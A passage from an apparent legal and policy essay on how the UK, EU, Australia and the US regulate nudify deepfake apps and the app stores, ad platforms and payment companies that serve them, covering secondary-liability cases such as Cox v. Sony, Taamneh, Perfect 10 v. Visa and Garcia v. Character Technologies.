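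A nudify site can escape in the same way. In November 2025 Ofcom fined Itai Tech Ltd, the operator of Undress.cc, £50,000 for missing age checks and £5,000 for failing to answer Ofcom's questions, according to BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks*. The site was by then unavailable from UK addresses. An effective age check to keep children out would have cured the breach, while still letting adults make fake nude images of anyone they had a photograph of.

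In a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety, Oliver Griffiths, set out the changes he would like (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). He wants Ofcom to be able to obtain orders pre-emptively against a site that has geoblocked the UK but could easily return, and to obtain orders solely because a fine is unpaid. He also wants an easier test for urgent interim orders, and a clear rule that an order can be extended to mirror sites without returning to court.

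The same letter contains the best evidence for going after a site's suppliers. Ofcom had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, worth over £7 million. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Most of the others were small, based overseas and had no British assets, and some had set themselves up to avoid enforcement. Visa and Google could not avoid it in these ways. But Ofcom cannot make them act until it has built a case against the site, and the site can defeat that case by nominally leaving the country.

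### The UK's nudification offence

Parliament has since made the tools themselves illegal. Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June, makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "generator of purported intimate images". A tool qualifies if a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would consider that the defendant was making or supplying it to generate such images. Hanson and Levitt (2026), in their *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, explained for the government that the offence would reach apps, websites, models and bots. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Managers who consented to or connived in their company's offence are personally guilty.

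This test works better against disguised apps than AB 621's primary-purpose rule. A prosecutor could rely on an app's advertising, sample images or user reviews, whatever the developer called the app. A defendant who took "all reasonable steps" to prevent nonconsensual images has a defence, but has to prove it. That gives the makers of general image editors a strong reason to build in safeguards and keep records of them.

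For app stores, the offence works much like liability after warning. A company that stores material for a user commits no offence if it did not know the material was a nudification tool and removed it promptly on finding out. The Act defines internet service providers broadly enough to include an app store. However, the exemption covers storage, and Apple and Google also promote, deliver and bill for apps. A prosecutor might argue that this makes a store a supplier in its own right. Payment companies look safer, since handling money for a tool would not naturally count as supplying it.

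The new offence does not give Ofcom a direct way to cut off a foreign site's income. Disruption orders depend on breaches of the Online Safety Act, while police and prosecutors enforce the new offence, which is in a different statute. The offence covers acts abroad by UK nationals and companies, but it would not make a developer in Guangxi easier to arrest.

Other British measures apply once the images exist. The Crime and Policing Act also gives platforms 48 hours to remove reported intimate images, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

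### App stores and British children

The UK could still impose standing duties on app stores without a new Act of Parliament. Section 215 of the Online Safety Act lets a minister extend the law to them by regulation, including fees, information demands and fines. Ofcom must first publish a report on children's use of app stores, and the minister must then conclude that harmful content in the stores, or in the apps they carry, poses a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children.

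Ofcom's *Call for evidence* (2025) for the report closed on 1 December 2025. Ofcom asked what part stores play in children encountering harmful content, how well stores check ages, and whether more checks or other measures in the stores would protect children better. In *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026*, Ofcom said it would publish the findings by January 2027. No duty under section 215 can begin before then. Ministers may also be able to act through a separate 2026 power to restrict children's access to online services. Reed Smith's *UK Government gains a faster route to regulation on online safety* describes this power as a way to impose far-reaching requirements without primary legislation.

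Regulations under section 215 may aim only to reduce harm to children. They could make it harder for a 14-year-old to download an undressing app, which would help with the cases in schools, but they could not require a store to keep it from a man who wants to use it on a colleague.

### Europe's duties on the largest platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act is closer to the general duty that supporters want. It applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. In April 2023 the European Commission designated Apple's App Store and Google Play as subject to these rules, along with Facebook, Instagram and Google Search.

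Each of these services must assess its "systemic risks" at least once a year. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, and the law names gender-based violence and the protection of minors. The company must then adopt reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found, and pay an independent auditor to check them. It must do all of this even if no one has complained. If the measures are inadequate, the Commission can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Apple or Google that could be well over $10 billion, so the law's weakness is not the size of its fines.

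In October 2025 the Commission asked Apple and Google how they manage the risk of people downloading illegal or harmful apps from their stores, and specifically mentioned nudify apps. Such a request is a preliminary step, not an accusation. But it shows that the Commission considers nudify apps to be covered by the stores' duties to manage risk, which makes it hard for a store to omit them from its next risk assessment.

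Two narrower duties are easier to check. The largest platforms must keep the kind of public advertisement archive that exposed GatherOne's role. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was partly for a deficient ad archive. Platforms that let consumers buy from traders must also collect each trader's name, address, identification and payment details, and make their best efforts to verify them. In February 2025 Apple began removing apps from its European stores if their developers had not supplied trader information. These details could help a regulator trace an anonymous developer, although the developer could still register through a shell company.

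BAfter, which charged in euros, was in Google Play while all these duties were in force. But one app cannot show that Google's system as a whole fell short. This is a difficulty with rules about systems, because the Commission has to prove that the company's overall measures were unreasonable, and a few dozen bad apps among millions may not be enough evidence.

The Digital Services Act also leaves out payment companies. It regulates firms that transmit, cache or host information for other people, and a card network does none of these for a nudify site.

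The EU has dealt with the tools separately, by amending its AI Act. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to prohibit AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers putting a system on the market for that purpose, or without reasonable safeguards against it, and using a system to make such material. The negotiators gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply, so there has been almost no time for enforcement. Prohibited practices carry the Act's highest fines.

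The amendment targets the firms that provide and use AI systems. An app store does not normally put an app on the market in its own name, so the ban would not usually apply to it directly. But the amendment helps settle what counts as an illegal product, and a store that learns it is hosting one risks losing the Digital Services Act's protection from liability for other people's content.

### Australia's online safety regulator

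Australia has had a specialist regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, for longer than any other country. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry bodies draft safety codes, and eSafety registers them if it finds them adequate. If not, it can write its own binding standard. A code for app stores came into force on 16 December 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *App Distribution Services Online Safety Code*.

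That code covers the most serious illegal material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorism. It applies to every store that operates in Australia, whether or not anyone has complained. eSafety can direct a store that breaks the code to comply, and a store that disobeys faces a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million. A second group of codes, which began to apply to app stores in March 2026, covers children's access to pornography and other adult material.

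eSafety also has powers over individual services. It can order a store to stop offering an app that helps people post the most serious material, usually after other notices have failed. eSafety's *Online Content Scheme* (2025) adds that it can ask the Federal Court to stop a service altogether if its continued operation is a significant risk to community safety. The first power fits nudify apps badly, since an app can make a picture without helping anyone to post it.

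eSafety's main success against nudify services came from acting directly against a provider. In September 2025 it formally warned a UK-based company whose undressing sites were getting about 100,000 visits a month from Australia and had featured in cases at schools. The warning relied on a standard that requires generative AI services to have safeguards against child sexual abuse material. In November the company withdrew its three services from Australia. eSafety also got Hugging Face to change its terms to require people who share models to take steps against misuse.

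The withdrawal took about two months, much less time than San Francisco needed to get its first settlement, but it may be less complete. The company blocked Australian users but did not have to close, so customers elsewhere could keep using its service, as could any Australian who hid their location.

In September 2025 the Australian government promised to go further by banning nudify tools and making technology companies responsible for preventing access to them. It has also promised a digital duty of care for platforms, so that eSafety would not have to identify each piece of material first. How much the duty adds will depend on whether it covers app stores and ad sellers as well as social media. It would also need to protect the people in the pictures, not only the users of the service. Existing Australian law is much stronger against nudify tools that can produce images of children than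 against those whose victims are all adults.

### Making payment systems block gambling

The United States has already tried giving payment companies a standing duty to block a trade. By the early 2000s, Americans were betting on offshore websites that US authorities could not easily shut down. In 2006 Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which bars gambling businesses from knowingly accepting payments for unlawful online bets. It also required the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to write rules for payment systems.

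Those rules, mandatory from June 2010, cover card systems, bank transfers, cheques and money transmitters. Firms in those systems must have written policies "reasonably designed" to identify and block the forbidden payments, or otherwise prevent them. Most of the work falls to the firm that deals directly with the merchant. Before opening an account, the acquirer should find out what business the customer is in and, if there is a risk of online gambling, ask for evidence that it is legal.

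Card systems can also rely on each merchant's category code. Gambling has its own code. When a customer tries to pay an online casino, the customer's bank receives that code with the authorisation request and can decline the payment without knowing anything about the particular site.

Only the firms' own financial regulators and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can enforce the payment rules, using their ordinary powers. A gambler's family cannot sue a bank for letting a payment through. The Act also protects a bank from liability for blocking a payment that it reasonably believed was forbidden, so banks have little reason to worry about blocking too much. After New Jersey legalised online casinos in 2013, many card issuers kept declining payments to them, and the card networks later introduced separate codes for licensed gambling.

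Copying this law for nudify sites would require adding a definition of the banned tools and a code that identifies the sites. The Act relies on other federal and state laws, most of which already existed, to define illegal gambling. No federal statute bans nudification tools, so Congress would have to write a definition or borrow from states such as Minnesota, which would require banks to apply different rules in different places. An online casino has to present itself as a casino to attract gamblers, but a nudify site can tell its bank that it sells photo editing, so the duty to investigate merchants would matter more than the code. That duty would fall on acquirers and processors, since the customer's bank would see only an ordinary purchase.

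### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act leaves out

Congress took a different approach to intimate images in May 2025 with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish them without consent, including when they are AI-generated. The penalty is up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a minor. Platforms had a year to set up a removal process. Since 19 May 2026, a person depicted in an image has been able to send the platform a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that it is nonconsensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it and must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

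The duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly provide a forum for users' content, and to sites that regularly publish NCII. The FTC enforces it and can seek civil penalties of about $53,000 per violation. Victims cannot sue a platform under the Act. A platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith is protected from liability, and the person who posted it has no statutory right to have it restored.

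An undressing app can comply with this law and stay in business. It may never publish anything, because the customer saves the image and posts it somewhere else. Even if an app store counted as a forum for users' content, which is doubtful, a victim could ask it to remove an image but not the software that produced it. The Act mostly doesn't cover ads either, unless the ad itself shows an intimate picture of someone who can report it. Payment companies have no duties under the Act. It protects people from continued publication, so a victim has to make a new request for each new picture.

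### Age checks in American app stores

Several US states have given app stores a different standing duty. In March 2025 Utah became the first to pass an App Store Accountability Act, and Texas and Louisiana soon followed. These laws generally require a store to determine the age group of every account holder, link a child's account to a parent's, and get the parent's consent before the child downloads an app or buys something in it. The store must also tell developers a user's age group.

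A technology industry association and a group of students challenged the Texas law, which was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. Judge Robert Pitman issued a preliminary injunction against it on 23 December 2025. He compared the law to making every bookshop check each customer's age at the door and require a parent's permission before a child could buy a book. Because the law restricted access to a vast amount of lawful speech, he applied the most demanding constitutional test and held that the law would probably fail it. Texas appealed. The ruling was preliminary and concerned a law covering nearly all apps, from news to Bible study.

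A state might do better with a narrower law that required age checks only for apps that generate sexual images, because it could rely on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. In that June 2025 decision, the US Supreme Court applied a more lenient test and upheld a Texas requirement that pornography websites check their visitors' ages. California chose a lighter method, due to apply from January 2027, in which the person setting up a device states the user's age and the operating system or store passes an age bracket to apps, without asking for identification.

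These laws would have done little to stop BAfter. Its all-ages rating would have made it look harmless to a parent asked for consent, and adults could have downloaded it unhindered. Age checks protect the app's user, and they help the person in the photograph only when the user would have been a child whose parents refused consent.

### Duties and general monitoring

Opponents fear that a duty to find harmful apps will become a duty to inspect everything. A company that faced heavy penalties for each app it missed would scan all its customers' material and remove whatever looked doubtful. Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act addresses this concern by barring governments from imposing a general obligation on intermediaries to monitor the information they carry or to actively seek out signs of illegal activity.

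Most of the other laws avoid the problem by keeping the duty specific. A British disruption order names the site and the services that must be withdrawn from it, so a bank doesn't have to search for anything. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the duty begins when someone reports a particular picture. The American gambling statute expressly exempts online services from monitoring for illegal betting, though a court can order them to remove a particular site or link. Payment firms have to do more, but they mostly check merchants they have chosen to take on and don't read anyone's messages.

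The EU's Court of Justice has had to distinguish specific searches from general ones. In *Scarlet v SABAM* (2011), it refused to let a national court make an internet provider filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), it allowed a national court to order Facebook to remove copies of a post already found illegal, and versions so similar that Facebook would not need to judge them afresh. By that reasoning, a regulator could probably tell an app store to keep out clones of a banned nudify app, but not to look for every app that might be misused.

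The court went further for advertisements in December 2025. The *Russmedia* case began with a fake classified ad that offered a woman's sexual services and used her photographs. The court held that data protection law required the marketplace to identify ads containing such sensitive personal data before publishing them, and to refuse them unless the advertiser was the person shown or had that person's explicit consent. The EU's protection for hosts did not exempt the marketplace from this duty. Because the ruling concerned an online marketplace, how far it extends to ads on social media is open to argument, but it suggests that checking paid advertisements in advance need not count as unlawful general monitoring.

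Regulators have a good practical reason to treat apps, ads and merchants differently from ordinary posts. Apple and Google already review every app before listing it, ad platforms screen ads before running them, and acquirers vet the businesses they sign up. Checking whether they do this competently does not create a new form of surveillance. The argument is weaker for hidden features. To catch an app that adds an undressing tool after approval, a store has to keep testing apps it has already passed. To catch a misused face-swapper, it might want to monitor what users do with the app, and a duty to do that would be much harder to defend than a duty to test the software.

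Smith raises a different objection, about legal certainty. Companies should be able to tell in advance what the law requires of them, and users' freedom of expression is at stake whenever a platform removes something to comply. The phrase "reasonable steps" gives an app store very little guidance. A regulator can fill in the details, for instance by requiring stores to test every image editor with a standard set of photographs and prompts, but then it has to consult, publish and revise, a slow process that supporters of the Online Safety Act complain about.

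The size of the firms covered also matters. Smith cites a government estimate that the British Act covers 25,000 UK providers, 80% of which have fewer than ten employees, and warns against applying rules designed for giant social networks to volunteer forums. The EU spares small firms by applying its heaviest duties only above a threshold of 45 million users. But this means nudify developers can turn to a small ad network or an alternative app store, which can sell to them without having to carry out a risk assessment.

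## The case for liability only where harm is intended

Regulators can impose duties of this kind on a company regardless of its intent. Many technology companies and civil liberties lawyers want courts to apply a stricter test, under which a company that offers the same service to everyone is liable for a customer's misuse only if it intended to bring that misuse about. People don't normally call a phone company an accomplice to fraud, for example, even though it knows that some callers are fraudsters.

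Supporters of requiring intent worry mainly that liability based on knowledge alone would lead intermediaries to remove too much. Their legal support comes largely from copyright cases, because film studios and record companies have been suing intermediaries for decades.

### Lawful uses and unlawful purposes

In 1911 the US Supreme Court held a film company liable when theatres showed its unauthorised silent version of *Ben-Hur*. The company had advertised the film for exactly that use, as the law professor Tyler Ochoa recounts in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026). The Court contrasted the company with a merchant who sells liquor while merely supposing that the buyer will do something illegal with it.

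*Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984) concerned the Betamax, an early home video recorder that customers used to copy television programmes. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that selling copying equipment does not make a company liable for its customers' infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Recording a programme to watch later was one such use. The major sports leagues and the children's presenter Fred Rogers testified that they did not object to it.

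*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) showed the limits of that protection. Grokster and another company, StreamCast, gave away software that let people copy files from each other's computers. People could share any file with it, but they mainly shared pirated music and films. The lower court thought *Sony* protected the companies. The Supreme Court disagreed, explaining that under *Sony* judges may not infer a bad purpose merely from what a product can do, but they may consider other evidence of one.

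There was other evidence of a bad purpose. Both companies had set out to win over former users of Napster, a music-sharing service that copyright owners had forced to close. Neither had tried to develop filters. Both earned money from advertisements, so their income rose with the amount of copying. The Court cautioned that neither the missing filters nor the advertising income would have proved a bad purpose on its own. Together with the pursuit of Napster's users, they made the purpose unmistakable.

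Many nudify developers would clearly be liable under an intent test, because they advertise their products as a way to undress people. Intermediaries are less directly involved.

### Cox v. Sony

The Supreme Court narrowed the copyright rule on 25 March 2026, in a case involving the internet provider Cox. In 2013 and 2014, Cox had received more than 163,000 notices linking its customers' accounts to pirated music. Its policy was to issue up to 13 warnings and sanctions before closing an account. In those two years it closed 32 accounts for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury awarded Sony and other record companies $1 billion. An appeals court ordered a new trial on damages but upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to the infringement, because it kept serving customers it knew were infringing.

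All nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that a service provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it through specific acts, or that it sold a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox had done neither. Internet access has many lawful uses, and the Court found that Cox had repeatedly discouraged infringement with warnings, suspensions and account closures, according to Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

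For more than 50 years, lower courts had also held companies liable for materially contributing to infringement they knew about. Thomas rejected that standard, reasoning that Congress usually says so expressly when it wants to make one person liable for another's wrong, so courts should not expand such liability on their own. *Getting Online Copyright Right* welcomes the ruling and argues that the lower courts' theories about internet providers had no coherent basis.

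Ochoa objects that the majority overlooked the difference between a product and a service. Sony sold a video recorder and never dealt with the buyer again, but Cox could decide each month whether to keep serving an account. The objection applies even more strongly to app stores and payment processors, which take part in each new sale.

### Justice Sotomayor's alternative

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had restricted liability too much. She would have kept ordinary aiding-and-abetting law available in copyright cases. A claimant would still have to prove that the company intended to help the wrongdoer succeed, but a court could infer that intent if the company went ahead knowing that its act was certain, or substantially certain, to produce the harm.

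The record companies failed this test because Cox knew too little about who was infringing. A notice identified only an internet connection. In a family home, the infringer could be any member of the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some connections served hospitals, military bases, university housing or smaller internet providers with thousands of users. Sotomayor thought it unreasonable to infer that Cox meant to help an unknown person infringe.

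Her approach would distinguish a company that knows exactly what one customer is selling from one that knows only that some customers misbehave. The majority's rule leaves much less room for that distinction.

### Aiding and abetting in general

Most people in nudified pictures would sue over privacy, harassment or a statute on intimate images, so the general law of aiding and abetting matters more to them than copyright. The leading modern decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man murdered in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal terrorism statute, arguing that the companies had helped ISIS by letting it recruit and raise money on their platforms.

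The Court unanimously held that aiding and abetting requires conscious, voluntary and culpable participation in the wrong. The lower court had focused on how valuable the platforms were to ISIS, but should have asked whether the companies had culpably associated themselves with the attack. ISIS used the platforms as everyone else did, and the recommendation systems matched its posts to interested users as they did any other content. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* notes that it was not enough to allege that the companies did little to stop ISIS.

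The Court left open the possibility that some routine suppliers could be liable. It cited a 1943 case about a licensed drug distributor that had mailed far more morphine than normal to an illicit operation. It also explained that the required elements work together, so more direct and substantial help can make a guilty state of mind easier to infer.

Two years later, Mexico lost a similar case against seven American gun companies. It alleged that the companies knew some dealers were selling guns to traffickers but did not tighten control over distribution. The Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that Mexico had not plausibly alleged aiding and abetting (SCOTUSblog, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*). Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a manufacturer does not become an accomplice of every independent retailer it fails to control (The Volokh Conspiracy, *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's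 Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). Mexico also failed to identify particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had helped with.

These decisions make it hard to sue a card network or app store for tolerating nudify apps in general. They offer less protection to a company that keeps serving a specific app after learning what it does, because the claimant can then identify a particular wrongdoer and service.

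### How far Cox reaches

*Cox* interprets copyright law and does not directly change the law on privacy, personal injury or intimate images. It could still matter to some victims, because a victim who took the selfie that an app altered normally owns the copyright and could argue that the app infringed it. She would usually have to register the photograph before suing in the United States. A victim whose picture someone else took would not own the copyright.

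Lawyers disagree about how far the reasoning in *Cox* will extend beyond copyright. The most obvious area for dispute is trademark law. Since 1982, a supplier has been liable for contributory trademark infringement if it continues to supply someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing, which is close to the standard *Cox* rejected. Ochoa expects defendants to challenge that rule. A court could keep it by reasoning that the *Cox* tests came from patent law, with which copyright has a special historical link. But Ochoa sees no good reason for general principles of secondary liability to differ between copyright and trademark.

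Even in copyright, lower courts may find ways around the decision. Six days later, a California federal court distinguished it in a case against Twitter because Cox had discouraged infringement and Twitter presumably had not, according to law professor Guy Rub's post *The Cox Shock* on Technology & Marketing Law Blog. Rub expects judges to expand related doctrines more often than they resist *Cox* directly. But the Congressional Research Service, in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), expects copyright suits against AI companies and online marketplaces over their users' infringement to become harder to win.

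State deepfake statutes are easier to distinguish from *Cox*. Thomas objected to judges creating secondary liability that the legislature had not enacted, but California's legislature wrote AB 621 to expressly cover reckless as well as knowing help. A company could still argue that "aids or abets" carries its traditional meaning, including the culpable participation required in *Taamneh*, but it would have to explain why the same clause includes the word "recklessly."

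| Rule | What a claimant must prove about the company |
|---|---|
| Contributory copyright infringement after *Cox* | Intent, shown by inducement or a tailored service |
| Sotomayor's approach in *Cox* | Intent to help, which a court may infer from near-certain knowledge |
| Aiding and abetting in *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* | Conscious and culpable participation |
| Inducing patent infringement | Active encouragement, with knowledge of the infringement or deliberate avoidance of it |
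| Contributory trademark infringement | Deliberate inducement, or continued supply with knowledge or reason to know |
| California's AB 621 | Knowledge or recklessness, which courts presume after an unheeded notice |

### Perfect 10 v. Visa

The closest precedent on payments is the Ninth Circuit's *Perfect 10 v. Visa International* (2007). Perfect 10, which sold photographs of nude models, alleged that websites in several countries had stolen, altered and sold its pictures. Many of the sites had no physical presence in the United States, so Perfect 10 sued Visa, Mastercard, a bank and two payment companies. Perfect 10 said it had notified the defendants about more than 240 websites. They admitted receiving some notices and took no action.

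A trial judge dismissed the case before hearing any evidence, and the appeals court agreed by two votes to one. Judge Milan Smith, writing for the majority, held that processing payments did not materially contribute to infringement. The infringement was the copying, altering, displaying and distributing of the pictures, which never passed through the payment systems. A site that couldn't take cards could still give pictures away and earn money from advertising, or find another way to charge. Card payments encouraged more infringement by making it more profitable, but Smith considered that effect too indirect to count as a material contribution.

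Smith contrasted payment companies with search engines. Shortly before, the same court had held that Google could be liable if it knew that its image search was leading people to particular infringing pictures and failed to take simple steps to stop it. Smith regarded helping users find the pictures as more important to infringement than helping them pay. By that reasoning, an app store has a weaker defense than a payment processor, because it helps customers find the app and then delivers it.

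The claim of inducement failed because Perfect 10 had not alleged that the card companies promoted their systems as a way to break the law. The claim of vicarious liability, which in copyright law applies to those who profit directly from infringement and have the right and ability to supervise it, also failed. The card companies could withdraw their services from a website, but Smith held that pressuring a merchant financially was different from controlling what it did. He feared that ruling the other way would expose computer makers, repair firms and electricity companies to liability. He also worried that a competitor could send false notices to ruin a rival, and that card companies would stop serving legally risky businesses.

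Judge Alex Kozinski, dissenting, considered payment an essential step in the sale because the websites delivered pictures only after the card companies had approved payment. A person who knowingly lends money for a drug deal materially assists it without ever seeing the drugs. He argued that it should not matter whether the websites might find another way to charge, because users could also find pictures without Google. At that stage the court had to accept Perfect 10's allegation that the websites could not survive without cards.

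Kozinski also thought the card companies had enough control. Their rules already required banks to investigate merchants and drop those engaged in illegal business, and Perfect 10 was asking them to follow those rules. He did not think this reasoning would make electricity companies liable, because they have no contractual right to police their customers in that way. Congress could protect card companies, he thought, if it found the burden too great. Perfect 10 had also alleged that the companies adopted special practices to keep the offending websites as customers, which Kozinski thought made them partners in the business.

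Perfect 10 also made a claim that is especially relevant to nudify sites. It argued that the companies had aided and abetted violations of the models' right of publicity, which protects people against unauthorised commercial use of their identity. The majority rejected this claim because the companies lacked sufficient control or personal involvement. It contrasted them with a payment company in a California lottery case whose representative had assured an illegal website that his firm had a "stronger stomach" than its competitors. A similar assurance from a processor to a nudify site would be powerful evidence against the processor.

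Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Credit Card Providers Aren’t Liable for Third Party Infringement* (2007) calls the court's result mostly sensible but says it left the law in limbo. Ochoa thinks *Cox* now reinforces that result in copyright cases. The factual argument about payment is weaker for a nudify site that charges before it makes each picture. An unauthorised image may not exist until the payment clears, so Kozinski's description fits better than Smith's, though less well if the site offers free pictures to attract customers.

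### The tests applied to four intermediaries

An app store that lists a face-swap app is the easiest of the four to defend. Both the store and the app have substantial lawful uses, and listing an app on ordinary terms does not encourage customers to make NCII. A warning would give the store knowledge of misuse, but knowledge alone is not enough for liability under *Cox*. Sotomayor's approach would probably also protect the store unless a claimant showed that customers mostly used the app to undress people. The store takes a commission on each sale, so its financial interest is more direct than that of Cox, which charged a flat monthly fee. In a copyright case, that could support vicarious liability, which *Cox* did not address. Outside copyright, vicarious liability usually requires an employment relationship or something similar.

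An app store has a harder case to answer if its search box suggests "nudify", as testers have found. A claimant could call the suggestion an affirmative step, because the store is directing a customer who has typed only a few letters toward an abusive tool. The store would reply that software generates suggestions from what people search for and treats "nudify" like any other term, much as the recommendation systems in *Taamneh* treated ISIS posts like any other content. Leaving the suggestion in place after a complaint strengthens the evidence of knowledge but does not prove purpose. Emails showing that staff kept the term because it brought in sales would be much better evidence of purpose.

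An explicit nudify advertisement is the kind of message that proves inducement, but the advertiser wrote it, and the ad platform only approved and carried it. A human reviewer who approves an offer to undress any woman knows what the product is for, while an automated system may approve it without anyone noticing. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts once held an agency liable for knowingly advertising infringing works, though under the broader standard that *Cox* rejected. A claimant would have a stronger case with proof that the platform's sales staff helped write the ad or aimed it at people looking for such tools. It is uncertain whether a platform would be liable if it reviewed a complaint and cleared the ad, as Meta has done. Sotomayor's approach might allow a court to infer intent from that decision, but the majority's probably would not.

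The two approaches differ most over a processor that knowingly bills for a site selling nothing but nudification. Read literally, the *Cox* rule protects the processor even if it knows everything about the site, because its own service handles payments for all sorts of merchants and is not tailored to abuse as the site's is. The claimant would have a much better chance under the general law of aiding and abetting, because the processor knows who the merchant is and what it sells, and helps with each sale. Some customers might upload pictures of themselves, but the processor could hardly believe that most people pictured had agreed. Special terms or help in disguising the charges would strengthen the claim. A processor that served mainly nudify sites might fail even the *Cox* test, because its service would then be tailored to them. The card network is further removed from the sales, and could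 compare itself to the gun manufacturers in *Smith & Wesson* unless someone had told it about the particular site.

### Google's role in Garcia

A lawsuit over a companion chatbot shows how a large company can lose the protection that courts give to routine services. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became deeply attached to chatbots on Character.AI and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google.

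Google Play offered the Character.AI app, which until the summer of 2024 was rated for ages 12 and up. But in the claims against Google that the court considered, Garcia concentrated on the company's part in the technology, and the store was only background. The founders had developed an earlier chatbot model at Google, and she alleged that Character.AI's model was invented and first built there. Google later supplied specialised computing power. In August 2024 it agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the technology and rehired the founders.

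In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed two theories against Google to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Under product liability law, a component maker can be liable if its component is defective and causes harm, or if it substantially participates in building the component into a product that is defective as a result. The judge held that Garcia had alleged enough to treat Google as a component maker.

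The other theory was aiding and abetting, which in Florida requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial assistance. Google's employees had warned before the app existed that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. The judge thought this could support an inference that Google knew the later product was defective. On assistance, she distinguished *Taamneh*, in which Twitter's service had been open to everyone, because Google's services were available only to sophisticated customers and had allegedly been tailored to Character Technologies' needs.

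Google strongly disagreed with the ruling. It told Law360 (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*) that it and Character.AI were entirely separate and that it had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, criticised the inference about knowledge because the judge could not yet consider evidence that either company had dealt with the early concerns. Such evidence might have changed the result later.

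The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No jury decided whether Garcia's allegations were true, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

*Garcia* therefore offers little support for suing a company merely because its store listed a harmful app. It would be more useful against a company that supplied a nudify developer with a customised model, or perhaps an ad seller that helped the developer directly with its campaigns. The ruling also suggests that a company with several roles cannot defend all of them by pointing to the most routine one.

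### The incentive to look away

Critics of an intent test say that it rewards companies for not finding out what their customers do. A processor that never tests a merchant's website will have few incriminating emails, while one that investigates but delays acting may create evidence against itself. Sotomayor warned that after *Cox*, internet providers would realistically face no liability, whatever they knew and whether or not they acted. Goldstein, in *Prof. Goldstein on Cox v. Sony (Excerpt from His Treatise)*, shares her concern that the ruling destroys the incentives Congress created for providers to take reasonable steps.

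Defenders can reply that courts can already deal with deliberate ignorance. In a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*, the Supreme Court held that a company cannot escape liability through wilful blindness, which means believing that something is very probably true and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A store manager who told staff to stop testing an app because they would probably find an undressing tool would meet that description, but one who never ordered tests would not, because the Court excluded negligence and recklessness.

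This reply works better for aiding and abetting than for *Cox*. Wilful blindness counts as knowledge, but under *Cox* even full knowledge does not prove intent. The ruling still gives companies some reason to act, since Cox's warnings and suspensions helped show that it had not encouraged infringement. But Cox had closed only 32 accounts, so the effort required may be small.

Supporters of an intent test can answer better with Thomas's point about legislatures. Courts can keep the general rule narrow while legislators write specific duties for products they consider dangerous enough, with definitions and deadlines that a judge could not easily invent. A knowledge test would also leave companies an incentive to look away. AB 621 solves part of that problem, since a company cannot escape a valid notice by choosing not to investigate.

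## The case for neutral app stores and payment systems

An intent test limits what a court can demand of Apple or Visa, but either company can still drop a lawful business for its own reasons or because an official asked it to. Supporters of neutrality see that power as the bigger problem, because a business that loses card payments or its place in Apple's store may not survive. They want app stores and payment companies to serve all lawful customers on the same terms. Legislators would decide what to ban, and police and courts would deal with people who broke the law.

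### Who wants neutrality

Digital rights groups are mainly concerned about speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that overly strict payment rules can lead to the removal of material that the US government is forbidden to censor. Fight for the Future's petition *Don't Let MasterCard and Visa Censor Games* calls this "financial censorship".

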